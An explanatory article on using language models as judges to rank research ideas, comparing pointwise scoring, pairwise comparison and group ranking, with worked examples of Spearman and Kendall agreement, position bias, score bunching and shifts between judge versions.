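# Ranking Ideas with Language Models: Scoring One at a Time, Comparing Pairs, and Ranking Whole Groups

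## The task and the three ways to do it

Ranking ideas with a language model means using its answers to put candidate research proposals, hypotheses or planned experiments in order of promise. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, and it can work in three ways. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one idea per prompt. In pairwise comparison, it sees two ideas per prompt and names the better one. In group ranking, it sees three or more ideas in one prompt and orders them or picks the best. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGESTEALER*, divide the judging of text in general along the same lines and call the last protocol "listwise".

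Ideas need ranking because generating them takes far less time and money than testing them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes systems that generate hundreds of candidate methods for one scientific goal. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one idea in natural language processing, taking 103 hours on average. At the study's rate of $20 an hour plus a $600 completion bonus, that comes to about $2,660 per idea before computing costs. Testing three hundred ideas this way would take one person about fifteen years of full-time work.

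AI agents now do much of this labour, so the choice of what to run matters more. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post on how much of its research its model Claude does. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from about 1% early in the year, and collaborated on more than 90%. None of the measured work ran fully autonomously. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Claude studied how staff and models had carried them out, and separate Claude models assigned each kind of task a level of automation. The 26% figure therefore depends on language models' ratings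 and is subject to any errors in them.

An earlier Anthropic essay, *When AI builds itself*, concludes that once Claude can run the experiments, the open question is which ones are worth running. It describes research taste as an advantage humans still have, though a shrinking one. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions at which a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The increase is more informative than either figure, because Anthropic chose moments where the human's choice left room for improvement. The figures therefore do not show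 that the models choose better than researchers in general.

Whatever the protocol, ranking can only choose from the ideas already in the pool. Zhang (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, generated 16 rough ideas on each of ten topics and counted the distinct ideas that reached a score of 6 on a rubric. Reranking the rough ideas produced none, while revising four randomly picked ideas per topic produced about 22 across the ten topics. The reranked selection also had a lower average score than the first ideas on the list (2.74 against 3.88). One small model with three billion parameters generated and judged the ideas, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to stronger models.

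### One pool, three prompts

Take five invented ideas for one research problem, how to detect that a chatbot's answer is wrong:

- A: ask the chatbot the same question ten times and flag the answer if the replies disagree.
- B: train a small classifier on the chatbot's internal activations to predict errors.
- C: ask the chatbot for its confidence as a percentage, then correct that figure using questions with known answers.
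- D: have a second model search the web for evidence against the answer.
- E: flag every answer longer than 200 words.

| Protocol | Sample prompt | Sample output |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | "Here is a research idea: [text of B]. How likely is it to work, from 1 to 10? Give only the number." | 7 |
| Pairwise comparison | "Here are two research ideas. First: [text of B]. Second: [text of D]. Which is more likely to work? Answer 'first', 'second' or 'tie'." | second |
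| Group ranking | "Here are five research ideas: [texts of A to E]. Order them from most to least likely to work, without ties." | D, B, A, C, E |

Pointwise scoring takes five such prompts, one per idea. Suppose the judge returns 6 for A, 7 for B, 6 for C, 7 for D and 2 for E. These scores both rank the ideas and rate the quality of each one. E is far behind the rest, and a team that only tests ideas scoring 8 or more would test none of them. But the scores don't separate B from D, or A from C. Such ties were common with the judges of 2024. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) gave models pairs of chatbot answers and had them score each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 9. When they took each model's most likely score, GPT-4o tied on 17% of the pairs and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 35%.

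The level's reliability also depends on how consistently the judge uses the scale. The judge scores B and D in separate prompts, with no other idea to compare against, so a 7 for each means the same thing only if the judge applied the same standard both times.

Pairwise comparison settles the tie between B and D, because the judge reads both texts together. Its verdict is that D beats B. The verdict doesn't show whether D is much better or only slightly better, or whether either idea is worth testing, since even E would beat a worse idea. Five ideas make ten pairs, or twenty prompts if each pair appears in both orders to guard against position bias (a tendency to favour an item because of where it stands in the prompt). The ten verdicts then have to be combined into one ranking, which is difficult if they are inconsistent. For example, D may beat B and B may beat A, while A beats D.

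Group ranking orders all the ideas at once and returns only that order. The research system in *SciDER* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge a pool of ideas, eight by default, to rank without ties, once each for novelty, feasibility, impact and specificity. The system converts each rank into a number with the formula (n + 1 − rank)/n, where n is the size of the pool, and takes a weighted sum over the four criteria. With eight ideas, first place is worth 1 and last place 0.125.

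Those numbers show only an idea's place within its group, so the best of eight hopeless ideas gets the same 1 as the best of eight excellent ones. An idea's number can also change when its competitors change. To account for this, the system protects its best starting idea from losing its place in a later ranking against a smaller batch, and it ranks all the final candidates together at the end. Lin and colleagues chose rankings because they assumed that absolute scores vary too much from run to run to be useful for selection. Whether they are right is an empirical question that matters for pointwise scoring in general.

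How much the missing level matters depends on the decision. A laboratory with the budget to test three ideas out of fifty needs only an order. But an order within this month's pool doesn't help the laboratory decide whether the pool deserves any budget, or whether it is better than last month's.

### What counts as a correct ranking

Checking whether a ranking is right requires a standard independent of the judge, which is hard to find for ideas. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) calls an idea's value "only weakly observable" when someone proposes it, because that value depends on experiments that nobody has run yet.

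Expert opinion is the usual substitute. Si and colleagues could check it because reviewers had scored the ideas on paper before the 43 researchers carried them out. A language model had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had produced 19. On a ten-point scale of expected effectiveness, the model's ideas averaged 6.00 and the human ideas 4.83. Other reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, then scored the finished projects. The averages were 4.13 for the model's ideas and 4.78 for the human ones. The scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas, but with so few projects, the reversal in order was not statistically significant. Within each group, the scores before and after were mostly only weakly correlated, and for excitement about the model's ideas the correlation was moderately negative. A judge that reproduced the first set of expert scores perfectly would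 therefore have predicted the second set poorly.

Acceptance decisions at conferences and journals are plentiful, and they come from people with a stake in the choice. But a committee judges a finished paper, so its decision also depends on how well the authors ran the experiments and wrote them up. A modest idea with thorough experiments can be accepted over a better idea with thin ones. Two committees can also disagree about the same paper. Ideas abandoned before submission have no acceptance decision, although a judge sorting raw ideas will see many like them.

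Results are closest to what people want to know, but they have faults too. In the study by Si and colleagues, each idea had only one implementer, so a low score may reflect the idea or the execution. The scores also still came from reviewers' opinions, now about a short paper and its code. Mule and colleagues avoided reviewers by using public leaderboards, which list how methods perform on a shared test. They wrote descriptions of the methods without any results and formed 11,488 pairs, each labelled with the method that had scored higher. These labels are objective, but they record performance on one benchmark and don't measure novelty or importance. They also cover only methods that somebody got working and reported.

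Two methods may have no single correct order if each wins on a different benchmark. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) labels each pair by which idea does better across a set of benchmarks. Mule and colleagues object that such pooling can make the comparison less clear, so they tie each label to a single benchmark.

### Two measures of agreement

Most studies of rankings use Spearman correlation or Kendall's tau to measure how closely a ranking matches a standard, even an imperfect one. Both measures are −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other, 1 when the two are identical, and 0 on average for random orders.

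Suppose the laboratory tests all five ideas from the pool above and the resulting order is A, D, B, E, C. The judge's group ranking was D, B, A, C, E.

| Idea | Judge's rank | Rank by results | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman correlation is calculated from d, the number of places each idea moves between the two rankings. For n ideas without ties, it equals 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)). Here n is 5 and the squares add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

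Kendall's tau compares the two rankings pair by pair. They agree on seven of the ten pairs in the pool and disagree on three (A against D, A against B, and C against E). Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so here it is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. When there are no ties, a tau of 0.4 always means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

Spearman correlation is more sensitive to large errors in rank than tau is. If the judge had instead answered D, B, E, A, C, with the best idea in fourth place and the others in their correct order, it would again have three pairs wrong and a tau of 0.4. But the squared differences would add up to 12, and Spearman correlation would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. Pointwise scores often produce tied ranks, which require adjusted versions of both formulas.

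Neither number means much with so few ideas. Five ideas have 120 possible orders, and 21 of them have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.6 with any given standard, so a random shuffle does at least as well as this judge 17.5% of the time. Both measures also give a mistake at the bottom of the list the same weight as an equal mistake at the top. A laboratory that can run only one experiment cares mainly about which idea is ranked first, and this judge put the second-best idea there.

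### Consistency and accuracy

Accuracy is the judge's agreement with a standard, while consistency is its agreement with itself. Consistency has several forms. Repeat-run consistency is how often the judge gives the same answer when an identical prompt is run again. Order-swap consistency is the share of pairs for which it picks the same idea after the two ideas swap positions in the prompt. Measuring either one doesn't require knowing which idea is better, so anyone with access to the model can do it in an afternoon, whereas getting results from the ideas themselves might take months.

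A judge can be perfectly consistent and still rank ideas wrongly, so tests of consistency can't replace a comparison with the results. For example, a judge that always picks the idea with the longer description gives the same verdict on every run and in either order, and its verdicts never form a cycle, provided no two descriptions have the same length. If C has the longest description, followed by E, B, D and A, the judge ranks the ideas in that order, which is the exact reverse of the results. It scores 100% on every test of consistency and −1 on both measures of agreement with the results.

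Inconsistency limits how accurate a judge can be. Suppose a judge sees every pair in both orders and must pick a winner each time. If it picks the same idea both times, it is either right twice or wrong twice, and if it switches, it is right exactly once. A judge with an order-swap consistency of 80% can therefore be right in at most 90% of its verdicts, and could be right in as few as 10%.

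## Scoring each idea alone

A pointwise prompt contains the idea, a criterion (in the sample prompt for idea B, how likely the idea is to work), a scale and an instruction on how to format the answer. Before it answers, the judge assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word, or number) that could come next. It might give 60% to "7", 30% to "6" and 10% to "8". The software running the model then outputs one token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by these probabilities.

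### Two ways to read the score

The usual reading is the most likely number, called the mode. The alternative is the mean, which weights every number on the scale by its probability:

score = [1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 10 × p(10)] / [p(1) + p(2) + … + p(10)]

The division is there because the judge also assigns some probability to tokens that aren't scores. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), a study of recommender systems, applies this formula to a scale from 1 to 5 and checks that the probabilities of the five numbers add up to more than 0.9. A lower total would suggest that the model had misunderstood the request.

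Ideas B and D both scored 7 in the example pool. Their probabilities could look like this:

| Idea | p(6) | p(7) | p(8) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 7 | 6.8 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.3 |

B and D have the same mode, but D has the higher mean. If the software instead sampled one score for each idea, D would score higher than B 51% of the time, tie 37%, and score lower 12%. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues that the information lost by keeping only the mode is a main source of score-comparison inconsistency, where the item with the lower score wins a direct comparison.

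Wang and colleagues tested whether a gap of half a point reflects a real difference in quality, using pairs of chatbot answers with known human preferences. They took 2,985 pairs from the RewardBench collection and 1,132 from MT-Bench. The judges were GPT-4o and three small open models, and a tie counted as half a correct answer. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and question set.

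In pointwise scoring on RewardBench, using the mean score instead of the mode raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of pairs. The mean was correct on 72% of those pairs, whereas a tie earns 50% credit, and this difference accounts for 3.7 of GPT-4o's 4-point gain.

The gain was smaller when GPT-4o compared the two answers directly (89.7% to 90.5%). Llama-3.1-8B gained almost ten points there, but mostly because the researchers combined the probabilities from both presentation orders before picking a winner. In group ranking, which they tried only with GPT-4o, the mean left accuracy about the same but lowered the squared error, so the probabilities were a better guide to how sure the judge should be. The case for the mean is therefore strongest in pointwise scoring.

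How well the mean works also depends on what the judge writes before the score. When Wang and colleagues asked for a brief explanation first, the probabilities concentrated on fewer numbers. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's mean fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. These judges were from 2024, and current models often reason at length before answering, so a single run probably leaves even less spread to average over.

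Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, and others reveal only some of them. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that read images, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so the researchers had to assume a tiny probability for any score missing from the list. They also had to make sure the token they were reading was the score, because the judge's reasoning could contain other digits, as in "Step 2".

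The probabilities can be misleading even when they are available. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) found that weighting by probability raised average accuracy on pairs by up to five points. But it failed completely with Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, which didn't follow the prompt. The probabilities from Qwen3 14B were a poor guide to quality.

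### Coarse and bunched scores

The main weakness of pointwise scoring is that judges use only a small part of the scale. In *MARGEN*, Koshkin, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes market research reports and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 20 of them from 1 to 10 on six criteria. The pointwise scores all fell between 6.5 and 8.25. When the same model compared the reports in pairs, the resulting scores correlated only moderately with the pointwise ones (0.43). The researchers used the pairwise scores for the rest of their work, and these correlated at 0.6 with human experts' scores. The narrow range of pointwise scores may partly reflect real similarity in quality, since one system wrote all 20 reports from the same prompts.

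That doesn't explain the results of Girrbach and colleagues, who had 12 judges score pairs of chatbot answers where one was known to be preferred. The preferred answers often averaged above 8 on a ten-point scale, but two of the stronger judges gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Most competent text looks good when there is nothing to compare it with.

Newer models still have this problem. In November 2026, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had twenty current models review submissions on the four-point scale used by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of 24 papers a 2.

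The models could distinguish between papers better than these ratings show. Guo also asked each model to estimate the paper's percentile among all submissions, which is still pointwise because the model sees only one paper. On a small set of papers from the previous year, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings were higher for an accepted paper than for a rejected one 49% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. Its percentile estimates were higher for the accepted paper 66% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 51% with ratings and 72% with percentiles.

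Ties are a problem when a laboratory needs a single winner. If B and D both score 7, the laboratory has to choose between them at random. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the top score was tied when three judges scored about four chatbot answers per question. It was tied for 77–78% of questions when the judge could only accept or reject, for 60–66% on a five-point scale, and for 40–47% on a scale from 0 to 100. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a rate of 99% for four answers scored from 0 to 100.

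The same tie does no harm when the aim is to discard weak ideas. Idea E scored 2 and is discarded whatever the order of B and D. Bunched scores cause trouble here only if the cutoff falls among ideas with the same score. Suppose 5 of 50 ideas score above 7, 30 score exactly 7, and the laboratory wants to keep 20. It then has to pick 15 of the 30 at random.

### Finer scales

An obvious remedy is to offer the judge more numbers. Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Likert or Not*, tested this on search results, where the judge scores how relevant each document is to a query. Earlier studies had found group ranking better than pointwise scoring, but many of them had allowed only two scores, relevant or not. Godfrey and colleagues gave GPT-4o scales of 2 to 11 points on ten public datasets and compared the resulting orders with group ranking. They measured quality by NDCG@10, which is 1 when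 the most relevant documents fill the top ten places in the right order. These are the averages over the ten datasets:

| Method | Average NDCG@10 | Gap to group ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, 2 points | 0.527 | 0.058 |
| Pointwise, 3 points | 0.558 | 0.027 |
| Pointwise, 5 points | 0.568 | 0.017 |
| Pointwise, 7 points | 0.574 | 0.011 |
| Pointwise, 11 points | 0.571 | 0.014 |
| Group ranking | 0.585 | – |

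Most of the gap between scoring ideas alone and ranking them as a group disappears once the scale has five points. With the 11-point scale and four judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405b), group ranking was significantly better in only 9 of 40 combinations of judge and dataset, all from three datasets. Godfrey and colleagues used only the mode, so a weighted mean might have narrowed the gap further.

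Group ranking, however, was significantly better than scoring one at a time in nearly every test on two private datasets about US tax law, which the models couldn't have seen in training. The margin was slim for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Godfrey and colleagues point out that if a model has memorised a public dataset, both methods will do well on it and the difference between them will look smaller than it is. New research ideas are more like the private data, since a model is unlikely to have memorised them. They are probably also harder to score alone, because the judge has no query to check them against, as it does with documents.

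Scales much finer than ten points add little if the judge returns a single number. In the study by Gondara and colleagues, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values between 0 and 100, mostly multiples of five. The researchers converted the tie rate into an effective number of levels. For example, if two random answers tie with probability 0.1, the scale is equivalent to one with 10 equally used levels. By this and a related measure, the scale from 0 to 100 had 7 to 12 effective levels, and the five-point scale had 3 to 4. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they widened their scale from 9 points to 99. Ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores (the modes) rose from 17% to 20%, while ties between its mean scores, rounded to whole numbers, fell from 16% to 3%.

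In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on three scales. Models and humans agreed most closely on the scale from 0 to 5 and least on the scale from 0 to 10. This doesn't show that scales with fewer levels rank better, because the study measured whether the scores were equal, not whether they put the items in the same order. It also allowed fractions such as 3.7 on every scale, so a shorter scale didn't necessarily have fewer levels.

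### Rubrics, anchors and repeated runs

A rubric describes in words what each score means. Godfrey and colleagues got better results with one than an earlier team that asked for only a number from 0 to 10, though the two teams used different versions of GPT-4. A rubric doesn't stop scores from bunching. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges scored essays on traits such as grammar and cohesion. For each one-level increase in the human score, the judges' scores rose by an average of only 0.29 to 0.44 of a level.

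A rubric also doesn't make different judges equally strict. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, gave twelve models the official rubric for a Brazilian school-leaving exam, which marks essays from 0 to 1000. On the same essays, the strictest judge scored an average of 219 points lower than the most lenient, although all twelve correlated about equally well with human scores. When a rubric has several criteria, a judge's overall impression can also influence every sub-score. Asking about each criterion in a separate prompt halved this effect. For research ideas, that would mean one prompt for novelty and another for feasibility, doubling the number of calls.

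Anchors are examples of known quality. The judge can score them separately, and its errors on them can then be used to correct its other scores. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays with human scores were enough to remove most of the error that such a correction can remove. In the worst case, the share of essays that wrongly failed at a cutoff fell from 56% to 10%. The correction helps to decide whether any idea in a pool deserves funding, but it doesn't improve the ranking if it adjusts all scores along one rising curve, because their order stays the same. Anchors for ideas would need known results, so a laboratory would have to take them from its finished projects.

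Anchors can also go into the prompt. Gondara and colleagues had judges compare each chatbot answer with one fixed answer to the same question, which is, strictly speaking, a pairwise comparison. With this method, two of the judges agreed with GPT-4's choice of the best answer for 53% of questions, compared with 61–62% when they scored from 0 to 100. The test was unfavourable to anchors because the judges had a position bias and the answer under review always came first.

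Scoring each idea several times and combining the scores can reduce the effect of random variation. When Girrbach and colleagues had each answer scored ten times, the most stable judges gave their most common score in 70–80% of runs, while some others did so in only 40–50%. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority score from three runs agreed with human judgments more often than a single run did on average. Switching off random sampling made the scores repeatable but less accurate.

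Averaging many runs also approximates the probability-weighted mean when the provider hides the probabilities, but ten runs may be too few. With the probabilities assumed above for B and D, ten runs of each would estimate the gap of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.28, so the two could still be ranked in the wrong order.

Averaging more runs can't remove an error that is the same every time, such as a preference for longer descriptions. Sunkavalli's judges needed at most two runs to reach a conventional threshold for consistency, but on most of the essay sets their averaged scores were still less accurate than those of a second trained human rater.

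### Cost, independence and late arrivals

Pointwise scoring takes relatively little compute because the number of prompts grows in proportion to the number of ideas. Scoring 50 ideas once takes 50 prompts, while comparing every pair takes 1,225, or 2,450 if each pair is judged in both orders. Scoring each idea ten times would still take only 500. All the prompts can also run at the same time. In the search experiments of Godfrey and colleagues, group ranking used about 3.4 times as many tokens as pointwise scoring because the judge read many documents more than once.

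The judge sees only one idea, so other ideas cannot influence the score. This advantage is lost if several ideas share a prompt. Girrbach and colleagues also describe fine-grained scores as more robust to distractor features, which are traits irrelevant to the criterion, such as a confident tone.

Because each idea is scored independently, an idea that arrives later needs only one new prompt, and the others keep their scores. The new score is comparable with the old ones only if the judge and the prompt have stayed the same. Suppose a sixth idea, F, arrives after the provider has updated the model, and the new version scores ideas half a point higher. F gets 7.4 instead of the 6.9 the old version would have given it, and it overtakes D, which still has its old score of 7.3.

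Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured such changes on 300 research proposals adapted from conference submissions. They kept the prompt fixed and replaced each of three open models with its next version. The set of proposals in the top 30% changed by 37% for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Some of this was random variation, but these changes were 12, 35 and 14 percentage points larger than when the same version scored the proposals twice. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still distinguished good proposals from flawed ones. The direction of a change is also hard to predict. The new Qwen version was more lenient than the old one, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4.

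Guo found larger shifts in level among current models. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% of 183 randomly chosen conference submissions at 3 or higher, while Opus 5.5 rated only 10% that high, and no paper moved up. The two versions agreed more on the order of papers. On a separate set of 57, their percentiles had a Spearman correlation of 0.73. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 or 0.94 on a smaller sample.

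Changing the prompt can also change the scores. Guo's prompt told the models not to inflate or deflate their scores, and removing that sentence raised the share of papers rated 3 or higher by 8 to 21 percentage points. Replacing the general instructions that Anthropic's software adds before the prompt lowered Opus 4.6's share from 82% to 57%, but changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a rewording won't affect a new model's ratings because it didn't affect an earlier model's.

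A laboratory can't always keep the old version of a judge, since one provider withdrew a judge in the middle of Sunkavalli's study. It can instead rescore a fixed set of anchors after every change. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes in that study. Zhang and Yang propose a fuller check of about 200 calls. If the new scores have collapsed onto one value, the laboratory shouldn't use the new judge. If the order has changed, it should rescore the pool, and if the scores have only shifted up or down overall, it can convert the old ones. For a pool of fifty ideas, however, rescoring everything takes just 50 calls, fewer than the check itself.

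## Comparing two ideas at a time

In a pairwise comparison, the judge can give its verdict straight away or write out its reasoning first. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges to reason about pairs of chatbot answers. The judges learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answer and compare both answers with it, using about 500 tokens per comparison.

### Reading a verdict as a probability

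When a model picks the second of two ideas, its token probabilities show whether it was almost certain or nearly undecided, which the answer alone does not. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), researchers label two passages "Text 1" and "Text 2" and ask a model, for example, which is more emotionally intense. They record the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" as well as the answer.

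Suppose a judge comparing ideas B and D gives 36% probability to "first", 54% to "second" and the remaining 10% to other tokens. The probability that the first idea wins is then 0.36/(0.36 + 0.54) = 0.4.

As with scores, written reasoning makes these probabilities less informative. The alternative is to run the comparison several times and count the verdicts. This is the only option when the provider hides the probabilities, as did most of the nine providers tested in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026).

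### Position bias as a constant

A simple model of position bias uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when the two outcomes are equally likely. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability. If each idea has a strength on this scale, then

P(first wins) = σ(gap + b)

where the gap is the first idea's strength minus the second's, and b is the judge's position bias. A positive b favours the first idea and a negative b the second. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, trace the model to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) calls b a "home advantage", as in sport.

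Suppose idea X is stronger than idea Y by 0.3, and b is 0.5:

| Order | Gap (first minus second) | Gap + b | P(first wins) | P(X wins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Y first | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A judge that always outputs the more probable answer picks whichever idea comes first in every pair where the gap between the ideas is smaller than its bias toward the first position.

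We can still recover the right answer from the probabilities. The log-odds that X wins are 0.8 in one order and −0.2 in the other. Their average is 0.3, the true gap, because b is added in one order and subtracted in the other. Half their difference is 0.5, which is b. Converting 0.3 back to a probability gives X a 57% chance of winning.

Averaging the two probabilities instead gives almost the same result here, but Cai and colleagues prove that it pulls the result towards 50% whenever there is a bias. With a gap of 2 and a b of 2, it gives 74%, when the correct probability is 88%. The stronger idea still comes out ahead, so the choice of method matters only if the size of the preference matters. Log-odds are also harder to use when they come from repeated runs, because they are infinite if one idea wins all ten.

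### When the bias doesn't cancel

The cancellation works only if b is the same in both orders of a pair. It can fail if the bias depends on the ideas' content or length. Suppose a judge favours the first idea more strongly when that idea is long. X is short, Y is long, and X is better by 0.3 in log-odds. Coming first adds 0.2 to X's log-odds of winning, but adds 1 to Y's. The log-odds that X wins are then 0.5 when X comes first and −0.7 when Y does. They average −0.1, so the weaker idea, Y, wins even after the swap.

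Swapping the order also doesn't remove a preference unrelated to position. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had seven models choose between an English answer and one in another language. When the question was in English, most of the models favoured the English answer, even though the researchers averaged over both orders for every model except GPT-5.1. In the additive model, such a preference becomes part of the gap, like the effect of any distractor feature.

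### How large the bias is

Zheng and colleagues reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that every judge they tested had a strong position bias, and that most favoured the first answer. The same year, Peiyi Wang and colleagues showed that changing the order of the answers could substantially change verdicts. They proposed judging each pair in both orders and combining the results.

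Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges on 22 kinds of task. On MT-Bench, the best judges, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked the same answer in both orders 82% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku did so 57% of the time there and only 23% of the time on a set of software-development tasks. Most of the reversals weren't random, since the most capable judges gave the same verdict over 95% of the time when an identical prompt was repeated. The length of the answers made little difference.

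The study's main finding is that bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. The additive model predicts this, but part of the effect comes from how the researchers measured closeness. They used how far a model's win rate was from 50%, and counted each reversed pair as half a win. A judge that often reverses itself therefore produces win rates near 50% even if the answers differ greatly. For example, a win rate of 90% is possible only if the judge is consistent on at least 80% of the pairs.

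Norman and colleagues provide evidence without this problem. In March and April 2026 they measured how often 17 judges changed their verdict after a swap, on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs with objectively correct labels. The median rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. The judges differed widely:

| Judge | Verdicts changed, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed, JudgeBench |
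|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |

The two best judges showed almost none of this bias, even on the harder set. The researchers switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so these figures may not apply to normal use.

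It is unclear whether reasoning would have helped. Among judge models from 2024, Wang and colleagues found fewer cases of extreme position bias when the judge gave its verdict without written reasoning. Shi and colleagues found that the reasoning model o1-mini was as consistent as GPT-4o on MT-Bench (both 76%) and slightly more consistent on the software tasks (84% against 80%).

A laboratory can't take the direction of the bias from another study either. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small test. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its conflicting verdicts favoured the second position in 273 cases and the first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5's split was more lopsided, at 794 cases to one. A laboratory that wants to know b for its judge therefore has to measure it with its own ideas and prompt. The bias also matters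 more when the ideas are similarly promising than when there are obvious winners.

### Training the bias away

Whitehouse and colleagues tried to reduce position bias through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They trained judges on 22,000 pairs with a known better answer. They rewarded one pairwise judge for each correct verdict, and another only when its verdict was correct in both orders. They also trained pointwise judges on the same pairs, rewarding them when the better answer got the higher score. Because pointwise judges score each answer separately, swapping the answers can't reverse the verdict, but the scores can tie.

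They tested the judges on about 12,700 pairs with verifiable answers. The last column of the table is calculated from their results and gives half credit for a reversal or a tie:

| Judge | Reversed or tied | Correct, no credit for reversals or ties | Correct, with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained, pairwise | 44.1% | 30.2% | 54.4% |
| 8B, pairwise | 36.8% | 39.1% | 58.8% |
| 8B, pairwise, both orders must be correct | 28.7% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
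| 8B, pointwise | 9.4% | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| 70B, pairwise | 21.9% | 61.2% | 72.6% |
| 70B, pointwise | 13.7% | 65.0% | 71.9% |

Pointwise scoring wins at both sizes by the stricter measure, which the researchers emphasise, but the advantage disappears when ties get half credit. Half credit is the fairer measure for ranking, because someone choosing between two tied ideas by tossing a coin will be right half the time. On JudgeBench, with half credit, the pointwise judge is ahead at the smaller size (62% against 58%) but behind at the larger one (68% against 71%).

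The stricter reward also cut reversals by eight percentage points without making the average verdict more accurate. Consistently right and consistently wrong verdicts both became more common.

### Running both orders

Most people who use a judge can't retrain it, so they have to deal with position bias through the prompts. They usually run each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with JudgeBench's labels. Verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped were correct 60–69% of the time. When the verdict changed, the one from the original order was correct 47–51% of the time.

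When a judge's two verdicts on a pair conflict, accuracy is close to 50%, largely because one of the two has to be right. Counting such pairs as ties therefore loses little. Matching verdicts also call for caution, since these judges were still wrong on about a third of the pairs where their verdicts matched.

Recording a tie discards information if the judge's probabilities are available. In the example of X and Y, the two verdicts alone conflict, which gives a tie, but the averaged log-odds still favour X.

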